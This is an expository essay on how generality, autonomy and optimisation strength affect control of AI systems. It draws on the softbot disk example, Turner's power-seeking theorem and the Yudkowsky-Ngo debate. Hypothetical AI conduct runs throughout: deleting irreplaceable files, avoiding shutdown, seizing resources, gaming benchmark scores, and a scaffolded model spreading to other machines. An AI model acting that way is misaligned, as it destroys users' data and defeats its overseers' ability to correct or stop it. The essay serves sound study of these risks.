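# Generality and controllability in AI system design: narrow tools, predictors and general planners

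## What tools, agents and general planners are

Designers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems have to decide how wide a range of tasks a system will handle and how much it will do unsupervised. Some systems do one thing. A chess program plays chess, and a protein-structure model predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Others take an instruction in ordinary language, such as to book a flight or repair a program, then work out the steps and carry them out on a computer. *Generality* is the range of tasks and situations in which a system performs well. *Controllability* is how well people can predict, limit, correct and stop what a system does. A general system is useful because it can do tasks that nobody foresaw, which is also largely why people worry about controlling it.

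A *tool*, or tool AI, returns information or a bounded result and leaves decisions and actions to people. For example, a route planner proposes a road and the driver decides whether to take it. An *agent* chooses and carries out a series of actions to reach a goal. In *Tools versus agents*, Stuart Armstrong quotes Holden Karnofsky's version of the distinction, in which both kinds of system calculate the action that would maximise some quantity, but only the agent executes it.

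The word "agent" is used more loosely than this. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the disagreement over its meaning back to the 1970s and finds it unresolved even among the companies that sell agents. OpenAI's definition stresses that the system works "independently" on the user's behalf, while Anthropic's stresses that a language model directs its own process and its use of software tools. An older textbook definition, one of seven compared in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025), covers anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, including a thermostat. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues) finds no clear line and describes degrees of "agenticness", which rise with the complexity of the goal and the environment, with adaptability, and with how far the system can work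 without supervision. Treating agency as a matter of degree seems better. A program that drafts a command and waits for a person to press Enter is a tool, and it becomes something like an agent when the person turns off the confirmation, though the software has hardly changed.

A *general planner* searches over many kinds of action, in many domains, for a way to reach a given goal. The term applies whether the system executes the plan or prints it for someone to read. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention the theoretical extreme, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical description of an agent that chooses optimally across all computable environments. No computer can run AIXI, so it serves as a theoretical benchmark.

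### Plan search and the full disk

*Plan search* means generating candidate courses of action, predicting their results and picking one by a score. The idea long predates language models. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) imagined a software robot, or "softbot", that operates a computer by issuing commands. Its user tells it to bring disk use below 90 per cent, then discovers that it did so by deleting irreplaceable documents without copying them to tape.

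The search behind such a result has four parts: a set of actions (here, commands that delete, compress or copy files), a model that predicts what the actions lead to, an *evaluator* that scores each predicted outcome, and a selection rule that picks a plan based on the scores. A plan is a sequence of actions A₁, …, Aₙ. The model predicts the final state Wₙ that the plan would produce from the starting state W₀, and the evaluator gives that state a score U(Wₙ). For the softbot, U is yes if the disk is less than 90 per cent full and no otherwise.

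Suppose the disk is 95 per cent full and the softbot has found three plans. Compressing old mail would bring the figure to 92 per cent. Deleting a doctoral thesis would bring it to 88 per cent, and so would copying the thesis to tape before deleting it. The evaluator rejects the mail plan and gives the other two the same score. A planner that tries short plans first will find the plan to delete the thesis before the one that copies it to tape. This can happen without any malfunction, because the score doesn't account for the thesis, which the user cared about.

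The rule for choosing a plan also matters. A planner that accepts any plan scoring "yes" might happen to choose a harmless one. If the instruction is instead "make disk use as low as possible" and the planner takes the highest-scoring plan, it will delete everything it has permission to delete. Weld and Etzioni used the first rule in their own design, partly to limit computation, because a planner that must find the best plan may have to examine every possible plan.

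Researchers call this kind of outcome *specification gaming*, meaning that a system scores well on the stated objective in a way its author did not want. When the system learns the unwanted method in training, this is usually called *reward hacking*. Lassiter and Bent report that agents often exploit shortcuts to raise their benchmark scores and that current evaluations seldom detect or penalise it. Not every bad choice of method is specification gaming. Shavit and colleagues imagine an assistant that is told to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and buys its user an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The softbot did what its score rewarded, but the ticket does not get the user any supplies, so buying it looks more like a misunderstanding.

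A system that ranks plans can still favor a bad one when people are the evaluators. In a thought experiment by Armstrong, a system ranks plans by whether people would agree that its summary of each plan was good. A disastrous plan with an attractive summary can then outrank a decent plan described honestly.

### Writing down what must not happen

Weld and Etzioni's remedy was to give the planner a list of conditions that it must never disturb, whatever its orders. For the disk they wrote:

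`dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))`

A constraint can require, for example, that every file f either has a copy on tape or still exists. A plan satisfies a constraint C if every instance of C that held in the starting state W₀ still holds in the state Wⱼ after each action j from 1 to n. So the softbot must not create new violations, but it doesn't have to repair old ones. If a constraint requires that all of one user's files stay private and one is already public, the softbot can leave it public. An advantage of this definition is that no two such constraints can contradict each other.

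Before the planner adds an action, it checks each of the action's effects against each constraint. If an effect threatens a constraint, the planner has four options. It can *disavow* the threat if the effect was already true at the start. If the effect occurs only under some condition, it can *confront* the threat by making sure the condition is false. It can *evade* the threat by arranging for the constraint to hold anyway. If none of these works, it must *refuse* the action and look for another way. Take the command that deletes `paper.tex`. The planner can't disavow the threat because the file exists at the start, and it can't confront it because deletion has its effect unconditionally. It must either copy the file to tape first or give up on deleting it. The softbot will disobey a request to free space if the only way to do so is to destroy unsaved work.

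A weaker constraint, `restore`, requires only that the planner undo such changes at the end, for instance by recompressing any file it had to uncompress. A direct order overrides this one.

The checking takes little computation, but the scheme depends on human foresight in two ways. First, someone has to think of the constraint and word it correctly. A command that empties a file without deleting it would satisfy the tape rule, because the file still exists. Second, someone has to describe every action completely. Weld and Etzioni require each description to list every fact that the action changes, and they assume that the softbot starts with complete and correct information, that nothing else alters the world while it works, and that each action has a fully predictable result. If the description of a clean-up command omits that it also wipes the tape, the plan passes the check and the thesis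 is lost. Weld and Etzioni acknowledge these limits and end by asking how to relax the assumptions of a static world and complete information.

They also considered building safe reactions into the agent by hand, with no planning. They objected that engineers would have to redo the work for each goal and for each user with a different idea of harm, and a general-purpose agent has many goals. I think the same objection applies fairly to any list of prohibitions.

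 A wider range of actions means more ways to do harm, and someone has to think of each.

Recent evidence supports this. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviews 80 benchmarks for the security and safety of agents built on language models. In 85 per cent of them, the designers stated no rule precise enough to check. The few with checkable rules all concerned agents with a fixed job and only the software that the job needs, such as an airline assistant that must not help with a booking once the passenger has flown any part of it. That rule is a `dont-disturb` constraint, and it is easy to write because an airline assistant can do only a few kinds of things. However, the review covers only what benchmark designers wrote down, and some designers of general-purpose benchmarks may not have tried to write checkable rules.

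### Four properties that come apart

Describing AI as "powerful" or "advanced" conflates at least four properties, including generality and capability. *Capability* is how well a system performs a given task. In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) put generality and capability on separate axes. They place AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, at the top performance level in the narrow column, and the ChatGPT of 2023 near the bottom of the general column.

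*Autonomy* is how much a system does without a person deciding or approving each step. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers choose how much autonomy an agent has. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a program that can only use a calculator has a lot if it runs all day unsupervised. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) likewise treats an agent's capability as informing, but not determining, how much autonomy people allow it.

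*Strength of optimisation* is how thoroughly a system searches the candidates and how strictly it picks the one with the highest score. Neither Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme nor that of Morris and colleagues treats it separately. Yet in the disk example, a stricter selection rule was enough to change the outcome from the loss of one thesis to the loss of everything on the disk.

Four familiar kinds of system differ on these properties roughly as follows.

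| System | Generality | Autonomy | Capability | Strength of optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route planner | One task | Low: the driver decides | Beyond any person at that task | High: seeks the best route on its map |
| Protein-structure model | One task | Low: a scientist decides what to do with the result | Beyond the best scientists at that task | Strong in training; no search over actions in use |
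| Chatbot without software tools | Wide | Fairly low: it answers when someone writes | Uneven across subjects | Varies with training and with how long it reasons |
| Coding agent | Wide, within work on a computer | Moderate to high, as the developer sets it | High on many programming tasks, uneven elsewhere | Often high: it can revise and retest until the tests pass |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade real systems for autonomy and generality on scales from 0 to 5. A Waymo self-driving car gets 4 for autonomy and 2 for generality, ChatGPT-3.5 gets 2 for autonomy and 3 for generality, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with software tools gets 3 for both. The Waymo car is therefore the most autonomous of the three but the least general, and Claude with tools is more autonomous than ChatGPT-3.5 but equally general. Both language models are long out of date, and the grades are judgements rather than measurements.

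### What control consists of

Controllability can also be divided into predicting, limiting, correcting and stopping what a system does. For the softbot, *predicting* means knowing, before it starts, which files it will touch. *Limiting* means ruling out actions, either with a constraint or by withholding permission to delete. *Correcting* means both repairing the damage and changing the instructions so that it doesn't happen again. *Stopping* means halting the softbot partway through its task.

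The ability to stop an agent and the ability to undo its actions can fail separately. A working stop button doesn't help if the user presses it a second after the agent has deleted the only copy of a thesis. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) makes the related point that approval and reversibility are independent. Whether a person must approve an action depends on how designers set up the oversight, while whether anyone can undo it depends on the action.

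Feng and colleagues show the same unevenness in their five roles for a user, which run from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. A collaborator can take over the agent's work at any time. A consultant can pause the agent and ask for changes, but may be unable to take over or edit the output directly. A user who moves from collaborator to consultant is therefore less able to correct the agent, but can still stop it about as easily.

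Kasirzadeh and Gabriel hold that more autonomy always means less frequent or weaker oversight, while Morris and colleagues cite Ben Shneiderman, a researcher on how people use computers, for the view that high automation and high human control can coexist. If control means a person looking at each step, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are right almost by definition. If it includes limits that people set in advance and a reliable way to stop the system, Shneiderman can also be right, at least for tasks whose dangers people can list.

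### Foreseeing the win without the moves

Prediction differs from the other three because a capable planner is predictable in one respect and unpredictable in another. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, illustrates this in *Belief in Intelligence* with the chess champion Garry Kasparov. A weak player trying to predict Kasparov's next move can only guess the move that looks best to them, and would guess the same move for a lesser grandmaster in the same position. Yudkowsky therefore asks what someone predicts when they believe that Kasparov is the better player.

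An observer can predict that a strong chess player will beat a weaker one by knowing only that the player is trying to win and searches better than the opponent. The player chooses moves by where they lead, and there are usually many ways to win. To name every move in advance, the observer would have to play about as well as the player. The same is true of Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Kasparov in 1997.

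A reader's comment on *belief in intelligence* contrasts this with a pinball machine. Someone who knows the odds of each bounce can prove that the ball will reach the bottom, but the comment says that knowing the odds of each of Kasparov's choices is not enough to predict the outcome. That is slightly too strong, since complete odds for both players in every possible position would determine the chance of each result. But nobody has those odds. The weak player has only rough guesses, and a forecast of the whole game based on them would not favor Kasparov.

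The argument only partly applies to the softbot. The user can be confident that disk use will fall below 90 per cent without knowing which files the softbot will remove. A better planner is more likely to reach the target, but its side effects are harder to predict because they depend on the plan, and it finds plans that the user would never have considered. Chess also makes the argument look stronger than it is, since the rules define winning exactly. Where the evaluator only approximates what people want, a stronger search gives more confidence that the score will rise, but not that anyone will like the result.

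### The tradeoff as a question

The claim that general systems are harder to control is therefore too coarse to test without asking which of the four properties reduces control, and by how much. Strong optimisation and superhuman capability each seem to reduce it little by themselves. The route planner optimises hard but causes little alarm, because it only chooses roads on a map and a person does the driving. AlphaFold has superhuman capability and only outputs a protein structure. A self-driving car has real autonomy and its actions have irreversible consequences, but engineers can at least write rules for driving. Control is harder when a system optimises strongly over a wide set of actions, because the list of actions to forbid has no obvious end. If the system is also autonomous, there is no person who might notice an action missing from the list.

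The size of each effect is hard to measure because in practice the properties rise together. Shavit and colleagues expect gains in performance and generality to "unlock" the use of a system as an agent, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a clear trend towards increasingly capable, flexible, generalist systems. A developer who replaces a chatbot with a coding agent may change all four properties at once. If the new system then proves harder to control, the developer cannot tell from the comparison alone which change was responsible.

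## The view that broad search for plans is dangerous in itself

Some writers on AI risk think autonomy matters less than it seems to in explaining why a coding agent can be harder to control than a chatbot. Eliezer Yudkowsky, his colleague Nate Soares, the alignment researcher John Wentworth and a pseudonymous essayist called Veedrac all think the danger lies in the search for plans itself, once the search is strong and ranges over the whole world. In their view, a system that finds such plans is dangerous even if it only prints them.

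### From a hard goal to a harmful plan

Yudkowsky argued for this view in the autumn of 2021, in a long written debate with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was more hopeful about building safe systems. Yudkowsky's argument starts from the claim that harder goals take more planning. Adding up a column of figures takes none, but curing cancer takes a great deal, because many things have to go right in a complicated world and new obstacles keep appearing. Fixed rules wouldn't be enough, because they would have to cover every situation. He contrasts a book of regulations with a hunter-gatherer, who looks at the situation and works out what to do. He concludes that achieving a hard goal requires searching for plans, which he calls "consequentialism" (not the moral theory of that name).

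Effective plans for very different goals also tend to share certain steps. Money, computing power and allies help with almost any large project, as does avoiding being switched off. These are *instrumental goals*, which are useful for reaching almost any final goal. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue the same instrumental ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose version is the best known, lists preserving oneself, keeping one's current goals, improving oneself and acquiring resources.

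People own most of the resources, and they can interfere. A plan to make as many paperclips as possible scores higher if nobody can shut down the factory. Yudkowsky stresses that this is a fact about the world and doesn't depend on the planner's character. He asks readers to forget about minds and imagine a malfunctioning time machine that produces whatever outputs will lead to more paperclips later. The machine has no desires, but if killing its builders leads to more paperclips, its outputs will kill them.

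Wentworth makes a similar point in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a paraphrased conversation between him and the blogger Raemon. He imagines a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Most of the plans fail. Wentworth claims that most of those that work involve acquiring resources, and that most ways of acquiring resources are bad for people. He argues that this is because "get more resources" is a short instruction, while a full account of what people value would be extremely long, so few plans happen to respect those values. The argument does not involve an agent. Wentworth concludes that the difficulty lies in finding a good plan on the list, regardless of who searches it.

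The step from "hard goals need search" to "most successful plans hurt people" needs the most support. Nobody has listed the plans that would cure cancer, and whether most of them would hurt people depends on how one samples them.

### Why printing the plan may not help

If the danger comes from agents' actions, an obvious remedy is a tool that only outputs plans. Ngo suggested a more careful version, a planner that would describe how someone in a hypothetical situation could reach a given goal, without trying to achieve anything in its own situation.

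Yudkowsky granted that such a planner would be noticeably less dangerous, if anyone could build it. But a user could describe the real world and call it hypothetical. The planner would then produce the same plans as an agent, with no internal changes, and one more line of code would execute them. He also didn't think a human go-between would add much protection if the human couldn't follow the plan. In his example, the system designs molecular machines, and it makes no obvious difference whether the system sends the DNA sequences to a laboratory itself or a person retypes them into an email.

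Yudkowsky thinks the danger of a printed plan depends on how hard the plan was to find. He joked that he could write a perfectly safe one-line program that outputs a high-level plan for saving the world, by telling Ngo to do it, but nobody needs an AI to find that plan. Yudkowsky also believes that some developer will have to use AI for a *pivotal act*, a feat large enough to stop everyone else from building a lethal system, and he knows of no such feat within reach of a weak and safe planner. His argument relies heavily on the need for a pivotal act. Someone who rejects that need can agree that world-changing plans are dangerous in anybody's hands and still find plenty of uses for a planner of modest ability.

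Soares doubts that a complete plan for a hard project could exist. Commenting on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, he considers a programme of biological experiments. A complete plan would have to state what to do after every possible result. If, for illustration, each experiment had ten possible results, six experiments in a row would produce a million branches. A surprising result may also force scientists to revise their whole understanding of the problem, so the planner would have to work out those revisions in advance, including for results that never occur.

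The practical way to shorten such a plan is to include a step like "do some science and digest the actual results", but that step requires a reasoner. Soares therefore expects one of four outcomes when people ask a system for such a plan. The system may find no plan, or it may run out of time and memory, and either way it is useless. It may recommend running a reasoner, which people then have to make safe. Or it may ask for a stream of observations and return one step at a time, each too obscure to check on its own, so that people have to make the system itself safe.

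Other commenters tested this on chess, asking whether a perfect planner could write a book that let a beginner beat the champion Magnus Carlsen. One searched records of past games for an opening that made the opponent's replies as predictable as possible. Only about 20 per cent of games would still follow the book after six moves, and a typical game lasts about thirty moves. The commenter who had defended the idea gave it up. Chess is far simpler than a laboratory, so this supports Soares's argument for projects with many surprises. He accepts that the argument may not apply to some goals, and he thinks that an enormous amount of fast trial and error might cure cancer without any reasoner in the plan.

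### A script for more paperclips

Veedrac's essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* tells a story about a language model with almost none of the features of an agent. It predicts text, and it has no desires and no memory from one run to the next. In each run it can do about as much thinking as a person does in ten seconds. It has no information about what day it is or who it is working for.

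The user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. The user asks for a better way. The model writes a short program that prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs whatever code it returns. Developers would now call this a crude *scaffold*, ordinary code around a model that gives it tools and a loop in which to act. The model has learned that language models can write simple programs, and a program like this is a plausible way to get more paperclips, so the model could write it without having a goal of becoming an agent.

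Veedrac then imagines running the program, which might crash, or might send thousands of emails and place a dozen orders. In the worst case, one run of the model infers from its instructions that it is part of a larger, badly coordinated effort, and proposes keeping track of time. Later runs add error handling and a shared database, spread to other computers, and shut down competing branches. Eventually, a self-improving system uses every resource it can reach to get paperclips.

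In the story, however, the user reads the program and doesn't run it. Veedrac accepts that this is easier with a model that isn't trying to get its code run, but claims that being very good at general tasks ("optimality") makes dangerous options available, and that agents are the most readily available of these. If the user forbids the model to call itself, it can suggest calling a different model. If the user asks only for advice about a paperclip factory, the best advice may include a technology that could kill everyone.

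The first half of the story has held up well, since developers now build such loops on purpose. The second half depends on a long series of things that different runs "might notice", and Veedrac doesn't estimate how likely any of them is.

### Inspecting the plans

People could also read the plans and reject the harmful ones. Whether this works depends on the ratio of harmful plans to good ones, as a calculation with invented numbers shows.

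Suppose that 1 plan in a million is good, and 1 in a thousand is effective but harmful. All the others fail, and the inspector rejects them. The inspector approves every good plan and misses 1 per cent of the harmful ones. A million plans then contain 1 good plan and 1,000 harmful ones, of which the inspector approves 10. So 10 of the 11 approved plans are harmful, or about 91 per cent. In general, if g is the fraction of good plans, h the fraction of harmful ones and m the share of harmful plans that the inspector misses, the harmful share of the approved plans is

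hm / (g + hm).

| Assumptions | Good plans approved, per million | Harmful plans approved, per million | Harmful share of approved plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good plans 1 in a million, harmful plans 1 in a thousand | 1 | 10 | 91% |
| The same, with a second inspector whose mistakes are independent | 1 | 0.1 | 9% |
| Harmful plans only 1 in a million | 1 | 0.01 | 1% |
| Good plans and harmful plans both 1 in a thousand | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |

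The same inspector is nearly useless in the first row but quite good in the last two. Wentworth in effect claims that hard goals put people in the situation the first row describes.

The calculation assumes above all that the system draws its plans at random. A system that tends to propose good plans changes g and h before any inspection. A system that searches for whatever the inspector will approve could do much worse than the first row because, as Alexander Turner argues, a strong search finds plans that exploit their evaluator. The calculation also assumes that every harmful plan is equally easy to catch and that the second inspector doesn't tend to miss the same plans as the first. If both inspectors miss exactly the same plans, the figure in the second row returns to 91 per cent.

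Commenters on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* disagree about how much the rarity of good plans matters. One measures rarity in bits, each of which halves the number of candidates. Finding a 1 in 100 plan takes about 7 bits and a 1 in 10 billion plan about 33, which doesn't look hopeless. People could train a model to imitate their judgements of plans and then optimise against the model. The reply was that if judging a plan takes ten hours and 1 in 100 million is good, people would need roughly 100,000 years to see their first good example.

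The commenter answered that people can learn from bad examples by ranking them. Researchers had already taught a simulated figure to do a backflip by asking people which of two attempts looked more like a backflip. Ranking works if plans range from bad to good in small steps. It would help much less if, for example, the most impressive plans were also the most harmful and the judges could see only the impressive part.

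### A theorem about keeping options open

Wentworth's claim about most plans resembles a mathematical result about most goals, which Turner and colleagues proved in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021). Their model has a finite set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a *reward function* that gives each state a number. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and it is optimal if no other policy earns more total reward. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

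Suppose a machine can either let someone switch it off, which is one end state, or keep running and reach one of three others, A, B or C. Its reward depends only on the end state it reaches. Four different rewards, such as 10, 6, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 10 in 6 of these, so the optimal policy is to allow it. In the other 18, the optimal policy avoids shutdown because the 10 goes to A, B or C.

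None of these 24 reward functions includes a term for survival. The machine usually stays on because three of the four end states that could have the highest reward require it to. With 99 end states besides shutdown, it would avoid shutdown in 99 per cent of cases.

Turner and colleagues use "most" in this sense. They take a reward function, shuffle its values among the states, and show that an action that keeps more options open is optimal for at least half of the shuffled versions, provided that the states connect in certain ways. They also define power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains their idea as the ability to achieve a range of goals. A first attempt is V*(s, γ), the total reward that the best policy would collect from state s, but that depends on a single reward function R. Their final definition averages over many:

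POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward the agent gets for already being in s, and the factor in front keeps the result on the same scale as the rewards. Suppose each end state in the example has a random reward between 0 and 1. After shutdown, only one reward is available, and it averages 1/2. If the machine keeps running, it can take the best of three, which averages 3/4. So the machine has more power if it stays on.

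The theorem is correct, but it covers less than people sometimes think. It concerns optimal policies, and no developer knows how to produce one for a task such as running a company. A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), extends the result to many other ways of making decisions, including any that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes. The decision-maker no longer has to be optimal, but it must still choose by outcomes, and it must be possible, roughly speaking, to point it at a different outcome by changing a setting.

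In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner predicts that learned policies will tend to seek power only "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on". This condition may not hold. Training reinforces whatever behaviour earned reward, so it might produce a network with a collection of useful habits and no tendency to look for new ways of getting reward. The theorem would not apply to such a network.

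"Most reward functions" also includes a huge number that nobody would choose. Developers don't pick one of the 24 at random, and if they reward the machine for allowing shutdown, they have picked one of the 6. A careless choice is more likely to fall among the 18, so the theorem gives developers a reason to take care, but it doesn't give the probability that a particular system will resist shutdown.

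The count also depends on how one describes the states. If the reward function distinguished between being switched off in the morning, at noon and at night, there would be three end states on each side and no bias. Turner himself points out that the bias towards keeping options open depends on the class of goals. It grows exponentially with the complexity of the environment when goals can depend on the agent's entire history of observations, but only linearly for some other classes of goals.

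### Philosophers on instrumental convergence

Several philosophers have asked whether instrumental convergence holds, and whether it would lead to catastrophe if it did. In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to test Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default result of building a superintelligent machine. He supposes that the machine's desires are random and asks which choices it would be more likely to make if it were rational. The biases he finds include one towards choices that leave less to chance and another towards preserving its desires.

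The preference for preserving desires fits Bostrom's list. It is less clear whether the preference for certainty does. An attempt to overpower people leaves a lot to chance if the machine might lose, so this bias could favour leaving them alone, but it could also favour disarming them first. A bias only makes some choices more likely, so to conclude that catastrophe is the default outcome, one would need to know how large the bias is and what else the machine cares about.

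Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't even require agents to preserve their goals. They and Gallow could both be right, because rationality may favour a choice on average without requiring it of every agent. Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument first needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. It might mean making success more probable, or it might mean that the act fits the goal in some other way. Sharadin finds that neither account supports the dangerous version of convergence.

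Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that AI systems may want some power, but they deny that such systems would therefore destroy all their rivals. States seek power too, and a state doesn't necessarily destroy all its rivals, partly because it may care at least a little about the people who live in them. This argument is reasonable, but it won't reassure Yudkowsky, who doubts that anyone knows how to give a machine even that much concern for people.

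### Chess programs and cancer cures

In his best-known reply, Ngo took Wentworth's argument about curing cancer and replaced the goal with others, from beating a grandmaster at chess, through solving the Riemann hypothesis (a famous problem in mathematics) and founding a billion-dollar company, to taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure each time, but it is plainly wrong about chess, because chess programs search through moves, score the results and beat every grandmaster without acquiring any resources. Anyone who makes the argument therefore has to explain how curing cancer differs from chess.

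One answer is that people have confined the chess program to legal moves and given it an exact definition of winning. A general planner with the same goal could choose from more actions. A commenter imagines it advising the player to ask the grandmaster about his trip to Madrid. The grandmaster would then realise that someone knows about his affair, and would lose on purpose. Ngo doesn't deny this, but he replies that a highly capable agent would misbehave on almost any task, so we learn little about chess or cancer from its misbehaviour. He wants to know how agentic the *first* system able to do a given task would have to be.

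Another commenter suggests that the risk depends on how difficult the task is and how entangled it is with the rest of the world. The Riemann hypothesis is very difficult but isolated, so a safe system could probably solve it, while founding a company is both difficult and entangled. Ngo accepts that this makes sense but asks why the line should fall at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level, which nobody in the exchange could explain.

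I think the test refutes the claim that strong search is dangerous whatever it searches over. The same comments give a further example, in which a computer tries every arrangement of 100 atoms, simulated in a vacuum, to find the smallest one that works as a logic gate. This search would be enormously strong, but it should be harmless because 100 atoms are too few to contain much besides a logic gate. If the search covered very large arrangements, it could turn up one that contains a computer running a dangerous program. The test doesn't refute the narrower claim that strong search is dangerous when the space is so wide that people can neither state their goal completely nor check the results.

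Yudkowsky partly agrees. During the debate he said it was plausible that a system could become superhuman at proving theorems without being much of an agent, but he and Ngo disagreed about science. Ngo argued that evolution shaped people to compete for power and hardly at all to do research, so a system trained on research might be much better at research than at taking over the world. Yudkowsky replied that nobody can train a system to be very good at driving red cars without also making it able to drive blue ones, because the two tasks have too much in common. Natural selection never rewarded anyone for building nuclear power plants, but people built them using abilities that had evolved for other purposes.

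Both arguments rely on analogy, and their strength depends on how much designing experiments and outmanoeuvring people in fact have in common. Ngo cited GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, which could do some reasoning but was hardly an agent. Yudkowsky thought that GPT-3 had memorised a great many shallow patterns and that a more dangerous system would have a dial that made it search harder. GPT-3 no longer gives either side much support, because developers now train models to reason at length and to act, and users can often choose how long a model reasons.

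### Whether agency and optimisation come apart

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarized the debate, agrees with Yudkowsky that plans with a large impact require this kind of search and that the search is a major source of danger. He disagrees about how much it helps if a system only states its plans. A stated plan can cause a catastrophe only if it is so complicated that the people carrying it out don't see where it leads, whereas an agent can carry out its plan without them. A system that only states plans would therefore have to be more intelligent to become lethal, and Shah thinks there is a fair chance that people could get the help they need before systems reach that level.

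Yudkowsky replied that if the plans are powerful enough to save the world, having people carry them out is no significant improvement, and if they are weaker, the AI is strategically no better than a rock. This argument again relies on the belief about pivotal acts, which leaves out the large middle range of plans that are worth having and that people can still understand.

A critic of Veedrac's essay goes further than Shah and argues that agency is not independent of optimisation power on any reasonable definition of the two. That is too strong in general, since a route planner optimises hard without being an agent. But for open-ended projects, Soares's own argument supports the critic. If no one can write out a plan for a changing world in advance, then the most powerful optimisation in such a world needs something that watches events and responds to them. Removing it takes away some of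 the system's power to do harm, along with some of its usefulness.

Shah also points out that search is dangerous only to the extent that its goal is bad, and he thinks the goal may turn out to be good enough without much special effort. Human behaviour offers some support for this. A commenter on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* observes that people are better at search than anything else on Earth and have complicated values, yet they don't constantly wreck one another's lives in pursuit of fixed aims. Someone trying to clean the kitchen in five minutes does behave like a single-minded optimiser, but someone looking for a new job may want a different job by the end. People also change how they treat animals, sometimes in the middle of their lives. A trained system might likewise have goals that change in response to what people tell it. The commenter offers this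 as a possibility to investigate, and such goals could also change for the worse.

### Where the plans come from

Wentworth's list and the inspection calculation both treat plans as random draws from an enormous set, but no real system generates plans that way. A language model learns from text that people wrote, and its first suggestions resemble what people would suggest. Even the model in Veedrac's story begins by proposing to buy the paperclips. Human plans involve shops, permits and colleagues much more often than conquest. If good plans are therefore as common as harmful ones among the model's proposals, the last row of the table applies, and about 1 per cent of approved plans are harmful.

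The form of a system's answers also matters. A commenter who otherwise sides with Wentworth compares two ways of asking for a cancer treatment. If the answer has to be a chemical mixture that doctors inject into a patient, a mixture containing tiny robots that seize power in order to do medical research is technically a solution, but an extremely complicated one. Simpler mixtures that kill the cancer, or kill the patient too, take up far more of the space of possible answers. If the answer is a program that runs on a server, the program has to gain a good deal of influence before it can treat anybody, and gaining more is then a small step. The commenter expects companies to build the second kind of system anyway, because a system with wide access to the world is worth more money.

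Those who share Wentworth's view can reply that a hard goal is, almost by definition, one that ordinary human plans have failed to reach. Asking a model for a better plan pushes it away from the plans that people usually write down. Veedrac's user, for example, gets the script only after asking for a better way. Developers push models in the same direction when they use *outcome-based training*, which rewards a system for the final result of a series of steps. The more the reward depends on the result, the less reason there is to expect the steps to resemble what a person would have done. Nobody can determine how far this moves a given model by reasoning about lists, but people can observe what agents do when they are free to choose their means. The incidents of 2026 are part of that evidence.

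## The view that narrow tools and services are enough

Even if a wide search for plans is dangerous, people may be able to avoid the danger. Many valuable tasks don't need a general planner, and a system that does search widely can leave the acting to people. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the second point in 2012. In an assessment of the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, he objected that its staff took for granted that an advanced AI would be an agent.

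### A planner that only reports

*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of part of his critique, uses Google Maps as a model for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do nearly any intellectual task that a person can. Google Maps scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change a setting and get another. Karnofsky wanted an AGI to work the same way. Using a fixed body of data, it would report the best action it found, the effects it predicts along the way, and other actions that also score well. The program would not be instructed to choose its report for its effect on the reader, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect deception.

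Karnofsky distinguished this from an "oracle in a box", which has its own aims and must be confined while people question it. He also thought his design was the natural one, since almost all software already works this way. Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could simply display its top candidate answers with a score for each. He expected any intelligent system to score its options before executing one, in which case programmers could leave out the code that executes it.

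He answered several objections. If the planner lacks data, it can recommend collecting more, and people can decide whether to collect it. If developers want a system that improves itself, they can run the process for a set number of rounds, then stop and use the improved tool. Some people might launch an agent anyway to gain power over their rivals. He thought the remedy for this was security, because people that reckless would also ignore any theory of how to make agents safe.

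### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky replied the same year that "show the user a plan" is a short English phrase for something that nobody knew how to program. Karnofsky had sketched the planner as a loop that predicts and scores the outcome of every possible action, then reports the highest-scoring one. Yudkowsky said the sketch didn't explain how the program understands what the user wants, how it predicts consequences, how it finds good plans without trying them all, or how it explains the plan it chose.

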